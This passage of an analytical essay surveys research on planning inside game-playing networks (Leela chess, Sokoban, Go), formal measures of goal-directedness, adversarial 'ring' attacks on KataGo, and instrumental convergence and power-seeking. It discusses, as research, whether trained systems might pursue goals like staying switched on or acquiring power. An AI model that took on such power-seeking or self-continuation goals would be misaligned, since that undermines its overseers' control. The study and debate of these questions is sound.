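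The team repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found effects similar to those on solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller. The network still represented the winning continuation, which raised the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to choose it. Late layers tend to favour safe moves, and most of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices. When the researchers shifted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

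Leela's network learns to imitate a tree search, but it probably did not learn its errors on the forgotten puzzles from that search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on those puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The override is presumably a habit that works in ordinary games and fails in unusual positions. The final layer still raises the network's tournament rating from 1,670 to 2,268, so its other effects must be very useful.

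### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have mostly studied a network design called DRC, which has three layers, runs through them three times for every move, and carries its internal state over to the next move. Unlike Leela's network, DRC learned only from rewards for its own play, with no search to imitate.

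Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they change when a wall blocks the initial route.

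To test whether the agent uses these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's internal state so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. With this edit in the third layer, the agent walked the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Third-layer edits to make it push a box the long way succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits. Editing a box's route in the first layer worked less well, succeeding in 56.2% of cases compared with 31.5% for random edits.

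Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted the directions of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Holding the agent still for the first six steps gave it more time to compute and raised its success rate by 4.7%. When it wasn't held still, the agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The 2018 author had argued that more computing power would not help a variant of AlphaZero to win in training, but in Sokoban extra computation did help, and the agent learned in training to get it using only legal moves.

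Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores planned pushes and steps in particular channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Small filters extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the other.

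Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4. Memorised board patterns would be unlikely to work on a board that much larger. Part of this method is also literally backchaining, since it starts from the target and works back to the box.

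Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser and is proof that such systems exist. In 2024 they had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans, because they had looked for such values and found none. Their later paper treats the strength of a path as a kind of value. It would be an odd kind, because it doesn't fall as a path gets longer, although the training reward penalises every step. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

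The network clearly plans, but whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The network represents the targets and keeps the paths that reach them. Its preference for short solutions is not represented in the values and comes from how fast the paths grow.

### What is known about Go networks

There seems to be no comparable study of a Go network. AlphaGo Zero's network, like Leela's, was trained to imitate a tree search guided by a network, and it plays at a professional level even without the search. Both facts make it plausible that the network learned to look ahead to some extent.

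The closest evidence is about how Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with almost exactly AlphaGo Zero's design, handles ladders. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. A single defending stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. Human players often read a ladder by imagining it move by move. In a set of test positions, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and about 3% with one.

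Most of this difference passes through one of the network's 256 channels. Replacing that channel's contents in the first five layers with those from a board with a breaker produced about 80% of the full effect. But the channel's contents were almost the same when one of the attacker's stones was somewhere else and the board had no ladder. So the channel appears to register a stone in a certain direction, and later layers combine this with other information. The network can thus predict a feature of a position many moves away, at least in simple cases, without that channel simulating the moves in between. Nobody has shown that the rest of the network simulates them either.

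The architecture also limits look-ahead. In each block of AlphaGo Zero's network, information can travel at most two points in any direction, so crossing the board takes nine of the 20 or 40 blocks. This leaves room for some look-ahead, especially in local fights, but the network can't spend longer on a harder position. It also starts afresh on every move, whereas the Sokoban agent remembers its plan and keeps improving it. However, Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. found signs of plans in Sokoban networks without this kind of memory, so it isn't strictly necessary.

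### Many patterns with a little look-ahead

On a more modest reading of these results, game networks rely mainly on learned patterns and use look-ahead only briefly, in certain kinds of position. This seems about right for chess, where the look-ahead reaches a few moves, depends on which squares the moves share, and can be overridden by a general preference for safe moves. But "pattern" shouldn't be stretched to cover a mechanism that represents a future move and changes the present choice because of it. Such a mechanism does what look-ahead does, even if it works only for some arrangements of pieces.

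The modest reading fits Sokoban less well, because there one simple procedure builds long plans, abandons bad ones and works on boards much larger than any in training. But Sokoban is unusually favourable to this procedure. The agent has no opponent, whereas a Go player's opponent can answer every move. Each push changes only a few neighbouring squares, and a plan is a path on the board, which suits a network made of small filters. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Jenner and colleagues warn that even chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

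These results are awkward for the random-draw view but don't settle the question. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks trained from different random starting points, so training seems to find planners regularly in that game. Most networks that solve Sokoban may still not be planners, because gradient training may favour planning for reasons unrelated to how common it is, as the climb in the row of cells favoured the lone peak. Checking this would require drawing networks by guess-and-check and looking inside them, which is practical only for very easy tasks. The participant who expected planning to be common was probably right about trained players of some games, but nobody knows whether it is common among programs in general.

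The evidence on goals is more favourable to the post's author. Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela's network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated higher winning chances for the position after the correct move. In those puzzles the network is rather like the author's brilliant player that doesn't prefer to win, because it rates the better position higher but doesn't choose the move that leads there. With enough search, the complete engine finds most of these moves, because its human-written search keeps returning to the moves that look most likely to win.

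## How behaviour can show which description fits

One can read "better modelled as" statistically. The better model is then the one that makes the system's observed behaviour more probable, after allowing for how plausible each model was beforehand. Researchers have built several comparisons of this kind, mostly to find out when it makes sense to treat a system as pursuing a goal.

### Devices and agents

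The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. When we take the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

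*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by a goal and planning to find the actions that best achieve it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

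An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, so the method averages over all of them:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. The first line averages over devices d, the second over goals u, and the weights w are prior probabilities. π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would act this way, allowing for an unknown rate of mistakes. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

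P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose a system has four possible actions at each move and four possible goals. We watch 20 moves, and each is the only best move for the same goal. An agent that errs at rate ε makes no mistakes in 20 moves with probability (1 − ε)^20. The average of this probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1 is 1/21. That goal has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent model gives the sequence a probability of at least 1/84.

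The easiest case for the device model is a system that is always in the same context and always repeats the same action. The model doesn't specify in advance which action that will be or how reliably the system will repeat it. Averaging over every possible set of four action probabilities gives the observed actions a probability of 3! · 20! / 23!, or 1/1,771. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 for "agent".

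The device model scores lower because it must learn the action from the data, while the agent model derives it by planning. More contexts give the device model more to learn. If the 20 moves fall equally into two contexts, with one fixed action in each, its probability drops to about 1/82,000 and the odds in favour of the agent model rise to more than 970 to 1. Ties between moves favour the device model. If two moves were equally good at five of the 20 steps, the agent model would split its probability at each of those steps. Its probability would fall from 1/84 to 1/2,688, and the one-context device model would be slightly ahead.

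Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small walled grid containing four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device's context is its last move and whatever lies in front of it.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
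| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route is stronger evidence for an agent than the direct one because a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach the distant balloon at all.

### AlphaGo as an agent

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to the original AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without any tree search. The network is entirely reactive, taking in a position and outputting a move. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

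The formulas don't refer to training, so a network found by guess-and-check that made exactly the same moves as AlphaGo Zero would get the same score. A program drawn at random from those that play Go well would also usually look like an agent that wants to win, because only programs that win are in the set. The agent description can therefore be the better one whatever process produced the system. *Against Instrumental Convergence* could have accepted that AlphaGo Zero is an agent in this sense and still called it a random draw from the good Go programs.

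How useful the description is depends on what we want to predict. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that people could once describe chess programs by their habits, such as moving the queen a lot. For a modern program, a human without a computer can do no better than expect the move that will lead to a win, as if the program were a time machine that had checked the outcome. Yudkowsky grants that AlphaGo doesn't compute its moves this way, and added a note that its loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post. Knowing the program's goal helps little in predicting a strange losing move, which probably depends on how that program works.

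Even in games that AlphaGo wins, the goal of winning predicts the result much better than it predicts the moves. Under perfect play, every move that keeps a won position won is equally good, so an agent model must spread its probability across all of them. A full list of the network's weights predicts every move it makes. Suppose the list takes 100 million bits, while the goal takes almost none but leaves two bits of uncertainty about each move, which must be added to the description. The goal then gives the shorter description for the first 50 million moves, or about 250,000 games, and the weights give the shorter one after that. These numbers are invented, but any fixed network would eventually look like a device to someone who had watched enough of its games.

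The result also depends on the prior. Under the length-based prior from the 2018 thread, the device description can never do much worse than the agent description, because the possible devices include a planner with the goal written into it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner, and a planner for Go can be very short if it has no time limit. A prior that also penalises computing time avoids this, but it doesn't penalise the agent model's planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on long goals, for example by doubling the number of bits counted for each goal. This is a reasonable fix, but no size for the penalty is obviously correct, and the choice could decide close cases.

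### Random policies and random rewards

The nearest thing to a formal version of the 2018 dispute comes from Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They compare two ways of producing a policy, which here means a choice of one action for every state. One is to draw it uniformly from all possible policies. The other is to draw a reward function at random, with each reward between −1 and 1, and then solve for a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy π₀ is

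G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random rewards) / P(π₀ | random policies)

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4^10 policies, so each has about a one-in-a-million chance under the first procedure. A policy that is the solution for one reward function in 1,000 would score about 1,000, because it is about 1,000 times as likely under the second procedure. In a variant of the second procedure, only some transitions between states carry a reward, so a good policy may have to head for rewards many steps away.

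These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which procedure produced a policy. If the two procedures are equally common and the classifier assigns probability p to the reward procedure, then G = p / (1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

The main experiment used 10,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions, in which every state had an action that led back to itself. Half had policies solved for randomly placed rewards, and the other half had random policies. The best single clue to a policy's origin was whether it stayed in the same state forever. The next best was how many other states it could have moved to from the ones it visited, followed by how long it took to start repeating itself. Solved policies stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits, which is roughly what one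 would expect from theorems about power-seeking.

The score compares the product of optimisation with a uniform random draw from all Go programs, including bad ones. A high score for AlphaGo Zero would show only that it is not such a draw, which both sides accepted in 2018. To test the random-draw view, the denominator would need to be the probability of drawing π₀ from the policies that already play well. Both procedures would then produce strong players, and the score would depend on finer details of their play.

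The method also works less well outside its best case. When Xu and Rivera made the transitions between states random, 10,000 reward functions gave almost as many different optimal policies, which a classifier could hardly distinguish from random ones. In a second test, a simulated taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. They expected policies improved by Monte Carlo tree search to score higher than the trained policies the search started from, but the two scored about the same. Changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops didn't lower the score either. The classifier had apparently learned to detect how often a policy stays in one place. Xu and Rivera describe these tests as inconclusive.

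### Goal-directedness by degrees

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. For every level of success at a goal, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. For a single decision d and a utility function U, this behaviour has the form

π_β(d) ∝ e^(β · E[U | d])

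With β = 0 all choices are equally likely, and as β grows the better choices become more probable. The measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), uses the value of β that best predicts what the system actually does, and compares the prediction with a blind guess:

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options, and the average is over the system's own choices. With several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well with β negative.

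The 2018 author describes a brilliant chess player that doesn't prefer to win. If "brilliant" means that it wins, a behavioural measure would give it a high score for the goal of winning. By that measure, no player could be brilliant without preferring to win, so the author's distinction has to be about what goes on inside the player.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested how the difficulty of a goal affects the score. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell as the area grew, because more policies could reach it and success was weaker evidence of aiming for it. By the same reasoning, beating professional Go players is strong evidence of aiming to win, since very few programs can do it. But when the researchers used the measure to search for the best-fitting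 goal, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares fitted it better than the stated goal.

All these methods can confuse a weak player with one that isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by measuring

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's abilities − random result)

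Researchers had language models build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly, and tested the necessary skills separately. They scored each model by how much of the possible improvement over random building it achieved. If random building gives an average height of 14 cm and full use of a model's skills would give 18 cm, a model that reaches 17 cm scores 0.75. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. A common reason was that they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

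It is useful to consider a game-playing program's ability as well as its results. A measure based only on results would treat the chess puzzles that Leela's network "forgot" like any other failure to find the move, but one that allows for ability could count them as failures to use what the network had computed.

### Goals that the games cannot tell apart

Any conclusion about an agent's goal depends on which goals the observer considers. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique best policy for some combination of goal and environment. Even a terrible Go program that always plays the same way is therefore a perfect agent for some goal. That goal may be little more than a restatement of the program, as the 2018 author said of utility functions obtained from the von Neumann–Morgenstern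 theorem. To avoid this, an observer has to limit the list of goals or penalise complicated ones. MacDermott and colleagues limit the list by scoring only goals about the state of the world, which excludes goals about the system's own actions.

The list of possible agents can also be too short. In one test by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device when the list included only agents with a fixed goal, but clearly like an agent when the list also included agents that change goals.

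In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that scores for it measure only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals come at different levels of detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. I think they are right about what the scores mean, but some of these distinctions can be tested. A Go program that plays for the largest possible lead will sometimes take risks that one that plays only to win would avoid. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo played only to win, because the size of its lead didn't seem to matter to its play.

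Other pairs of goals predict exactly the same moves. Let g₁ be "win this game" and g₂ be "win this game, and keep the computer running afterwards", and suppose that no move on the board affects the computer. Both goals then give every recorded game the same probability, so

P(g₁ | games) / P(g₂ | games) = P(g₁) / P(g₂)

A million more games would not change this ratio. The simpler goal may well deserve the higher prior, but that judgement comes before looking at any games.

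MacDermott and colleagues prove that if moves can affect a later outcome, such as prize money, only through the result of the game, then a player's score for goals about the result must be at least as high as its score for goals about the money. A player that cared only about the money would look fully committed to winning, so a high score for winning can't rule out a further goal.

A low score doesn't rule out a goal either. MEG is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect, and legal Go moves don't affect the power supply. AlphaGo Zero, like every other Go program, would therefore score zero for wanting to stay switched on, whatever its inner workings. Rajcic and Søgaard make this point with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. All its possible paths score zero, so we can't infer from the score whether the mouse would want cheese.

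### Situations that nobody observed

Two goals can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another, so the choice of tests matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in about two thirds of runs. Tests in grids without keys could not have revealed this attraction. These tests don't show whether the model has a habit of collecting things that are often useful or is just responding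 to a prominent object.

Even if we know a system's goal, its past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how each works in ordinary patients. It is then used on patients who take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on all the evidence from ordinary patients. For the new patients, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first model predicts an average result of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, while the second predicts 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An observer with unlimited records from ordinary patients still can't tell which treatment the AI would choose for the new ones.

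They also prove that past behaviour is enough to rule out a choice only if, roughly speaking, the new conditions were already common in the old data. New Go positions may be close enough to old ones to meet this condition, so a long record of games can support good predictions about further games. But if a player could act on its computer or its operators, it would be in a situation that no game record contains. A perfect score for "agent" inside the game gives no evidence about which goals, if any, it would pursue there.

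## What training leaves undetermined in strong game players

*Against Instrumental Convergence* claims that most programs in a selected set share only the properties they were selected for, and that a selected program does no more than its test required. Evidence on both claims comes from attempts to beat superhuman Go programs with strange play, and from comparisons between systems that learned the same game in separate training runs.

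### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Even without search, its network can compete with top professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

This attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. It had no access to KataGo's parameters and could only place stones or pass.

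The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then fills in the empty points next to the ring until it can capture the whole ring.

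The new attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It still won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it was losing, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

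The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a theory from KataGo's developer, David Wu, about why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. To judge whether a group is safe, a player has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it, because the opponent captures the group by filling them all. KataGo's network may do this by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works on a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the total can come back to where it started and include the same liberties again. A ring with eight liberties might then appear to have 16 and look safe when it is in danger.

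In a comment on the same post, Wu estimated that such a simple count would be right in more than 99.9% of cases. Notable exceptions occur in top professional play only once every few years. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation, which is that there was a convenient shortcut and too little data to correct it.

AlphaGo Zero may have trained on very few games decided by rings. If rings decide one game in 100,000, an invented figure, they would decide 49 of the 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Training draws its examples from the latest 500,000 games, so only about five of those 49 would be available at any time. Even these might reinforce a mistake, because the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it will rarely try to capture one, and the mistake will go uncorrected.

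In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training evidently had not reached such a strategy, despite using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on a single high-end graphics processor.

### Repairs that hold against known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained rings. A later network, using only 32 simulations per move, won all 50 of its games against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

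Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a Go program from scratch, replacing KataGo's small local filters with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table also includes a result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 simulations, taken from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research group's own summary.

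| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
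| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4% shows. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against in over 95% of games, given enough search. But it didn't learn what the attacks have in common. It lost again to new attackers that changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a human defender.

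In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of the repetition rule in force. The choice of version matters in far fewer than one position in 1,000, so training put little pressure on the network to learn to recognise those positions.

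The transformer program learned only from its own games, and it lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had never played it before. This is evidence against the idea that local filters cause the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. It is unclear whether KataGo networks later than May 2024 still have the weakness.

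*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related fragility in self-play agents for small poker variants and other games. The attacker removes some of the agent's legal actions, which no Go opponent can do. Further training didn't help the agents recover.

### A flaw that nobody selected for

KataGo's failure to handle rings of stones correctly doesn't favour either view. It fits the random-draw view, because self-play hardly selected for this ability and KataGo lacks it, even though human amateurs learn it easily. But the directed-optimisation view predicts the same failure if the optimisation was intense and the opponents were all alike. KataGo's training rewarded wins against near-copies of itself, and it is superhuman in the positions those games produce.

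Other programs share the flaw, which is more telling. Without further training, the attacker beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. A player who wins 3.5% of games is normally only about 580 Elo points weaker than the opponent, and no amateur is that close to these programs in strength. Humans have since used the ring attack to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

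These programs therefore share a property that makes them lose and that nobody selected for, which contradicts the literal wording of the post's first claim. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the KataGo paper, notes that Leela Zero trained at times on games from ELF's stronger networks, so the programs are not entirely independent. The transformer program is more clearly independent because it learned only from its own games.

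The flaw may recur because most networks that play Go well have it, which would support the random-draw view, or because gradient training easily produces it. The same two explanations are possible for planning in Sokoban.

On either explanation, a property that training didn't select for isn't necessarily rare. Miscounting rings is common because it comes with a simple method that nearly always works. Anyone who argues that trained systems will lack convergent tendencies because training never rewarded them therefore also has to argue that those tendencies don't come with something training did reward.

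### What recurs between training runs

Go programs from different teams differ in many ways at once, so a cleaner comparison is to train one system several times with different random seeds. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues did this for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

McGrath and colleagues first looked for human concepts inside the network, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate. As in the studies of look-ahead, they used probes, training one to predict each concept from each layer at each stage of training. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For the overall assessment of a position by Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, the score rose above 0.75 in the later layers. When they repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed very similarly.

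After 128,000 training steps, the estimated contribution of each chess piece to AlphaZero's assessment of a position was close to the value that human players commonly give that piece. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so this suggests that the rules of chess largely determine the values, although the comparison is with human tradition and not between separate training runs.

The agreement on concepts covers only those the researchers thought to test for. Most of the patterns they extracted from the later layers by other methods remain unexplained, and two runs could differ in those patterns without anyone noticing.

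The runs clearly differ in some of their openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, White's third move brings a bishop to b5. The table gives the probabilities that four fully trained networks assign to three replies.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
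| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference in chess theory between the first two replies. But each of the four networks strongly favours one of them, with two networks favouring each.

AlphaZero's selection rule helps explain how a network can develop a strong preference between equally good moves. If two moves have the same average value, the search picks the one with the larger exploration bonus, and the visits settle in roughly the same ratio as the network's probabilities. If the network gives the moves 60% and 40%, its training target is also about 60% and 40%. Training therefore doesn't correct the imbalance, and chance or a small error in the value estimates can increase it. The network then plays more games with the favoured move and presumably gets better at the positions that follow, which could strengthen the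 preference.

The post's description fits choices like this well. AlphaZero's training reliably produces a network with a good reply to the Ruy Lopez, but which good reply is arbitrary. The same four runs are too few to rule out rarer traits, since a trait that appears in one training run in 20 would be missing from all four about 81% of the time.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go, and their program won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Its network predicted about 46% of professional moves, close to AlphaGo Zero's 49%, though the two tests may have used different games. Like AlphaGo Zero, it had trouble with ladders. Its performance on a set of 100 ladder positions rose and fell during training, and it still made mistakes late in the run, even with four times the usual search.

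Difficulty reading ladders is another shared weakness that nobody selected for. A programmer can reduce it by hand, as in KataGo, whose network receives an extra input marking stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder. A trait that recurs across training runs can therefore reflect the design the runs share as well as the demands of the game.

### Fixed and rising pass marks

The post's second claim, that a selected program does only the bare minimum, is plausible for its paperclip factory, where the pass mark is fixed. In self-play the pass mark rises. To replace AlphaGo Zero's current best network, a new one had to win 55% of games against it, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Fifty replacements that each just met this standard would add more than 1,700 points on paper, so a program that did the bare minimum at every step would still end up far stronger than it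 began.

Apparent gains in strength can be illusory when each version only has to beat its predecessor. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock, beats the previous choice every time without getting any better. Tian and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in Go. When they rated each version of ELF by its results against the one before, its strength appeared to rise fairly steadily. Rating each version against a weighted mix of all of them revealed a loss of skill between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps.

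ELF still became superhuman, so the pass mark rose overall. But it rose only for skills that the opponents tested, and KataGo's opponents did not test the capture of ring-shaped groups. KataGo's nine rounds of training against specialised attackers raised the pass mark for these positions too, but mainly for the kinds of ring that those attackers built.

A rising pass mark is one reason the bare-minimum claim fails for playing strength. Another is that gradient training has no pass mark. Each step adjusts the program to reduce its error further, however small the error already is, and training continues until people stop it or it no longer makes progress. A factory manager trained to produce as many paperclips as possible would also keep improving, even though it has no opponent. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) cites a comparison of the self-play engine Leela Chess Zero with perfect play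 in chess endgames, in which more training greatly increased the number of optimal moves the engine found.

The post's author could answer that the loss is the real test, and that a network does no more than is needed to lower the loss. This is more defensible, but it gives up the reassuring part of the factory example, in which the program does an adequate job and then sits in an empty loop. Training still creates no pressure to do things that leave the loss unchanged, which supports the author's argument that AlphaZero gained nothing in training from trying to obtain more computers. However, the flaw that Go programs share in handling rings of stones shows that habits can arise without such pressure.

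Training also leaves the size of AlphaGo Zero's wins undetermined. It rewards only winning, so once a game is safely won, nothing in its training favours the moves that would win by more. According to the forum post on the ring attack, programs vulnerable to the attack often play small, slack moves elsewhere on the board while the human closes in on the ring, much as AlphaGo did when it was far ahead.

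## Convergent behaviour inside the game

One reply to *Against Instrumental Convergence* was that a planning chess program should show convergence "in the domain of chess", by often carrying out sub-plans that serve many other chess plans. The author answered that Bostrom would presumably expect more than that, even of a chess program, and that convergence within chess is harmless.

Both models are compatible with the claim that strong players converge in how they play. The claim is worth checking because a game is one of the few places where anyone can do so, and because the result shows whether calling a program "random" makes any difference.

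The thread contains an informal argument for it. The participant who expected most competent programs to reason backwards from outcomes argued that a program can easily end up choosing one of the "massive array of outcomes" that power makes possible, however it makes its decisions. The post's author compared this to entropy. If there are many dangerous states and few safe ones, most powerful agents will move to a dangerous one. The author found this reasonable, but objected that agents don't start out with power and won't acquire a dangerous amount by accident.

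### Counting outcomes in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli made the counting argument exact in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In their main example, Pac-Man has a ghost on its left. It dies at once if it goes left, but can end up with either a cherry or an apple if it goes right. Let A be the set that contains only death, and B the set that contains the two fruits.

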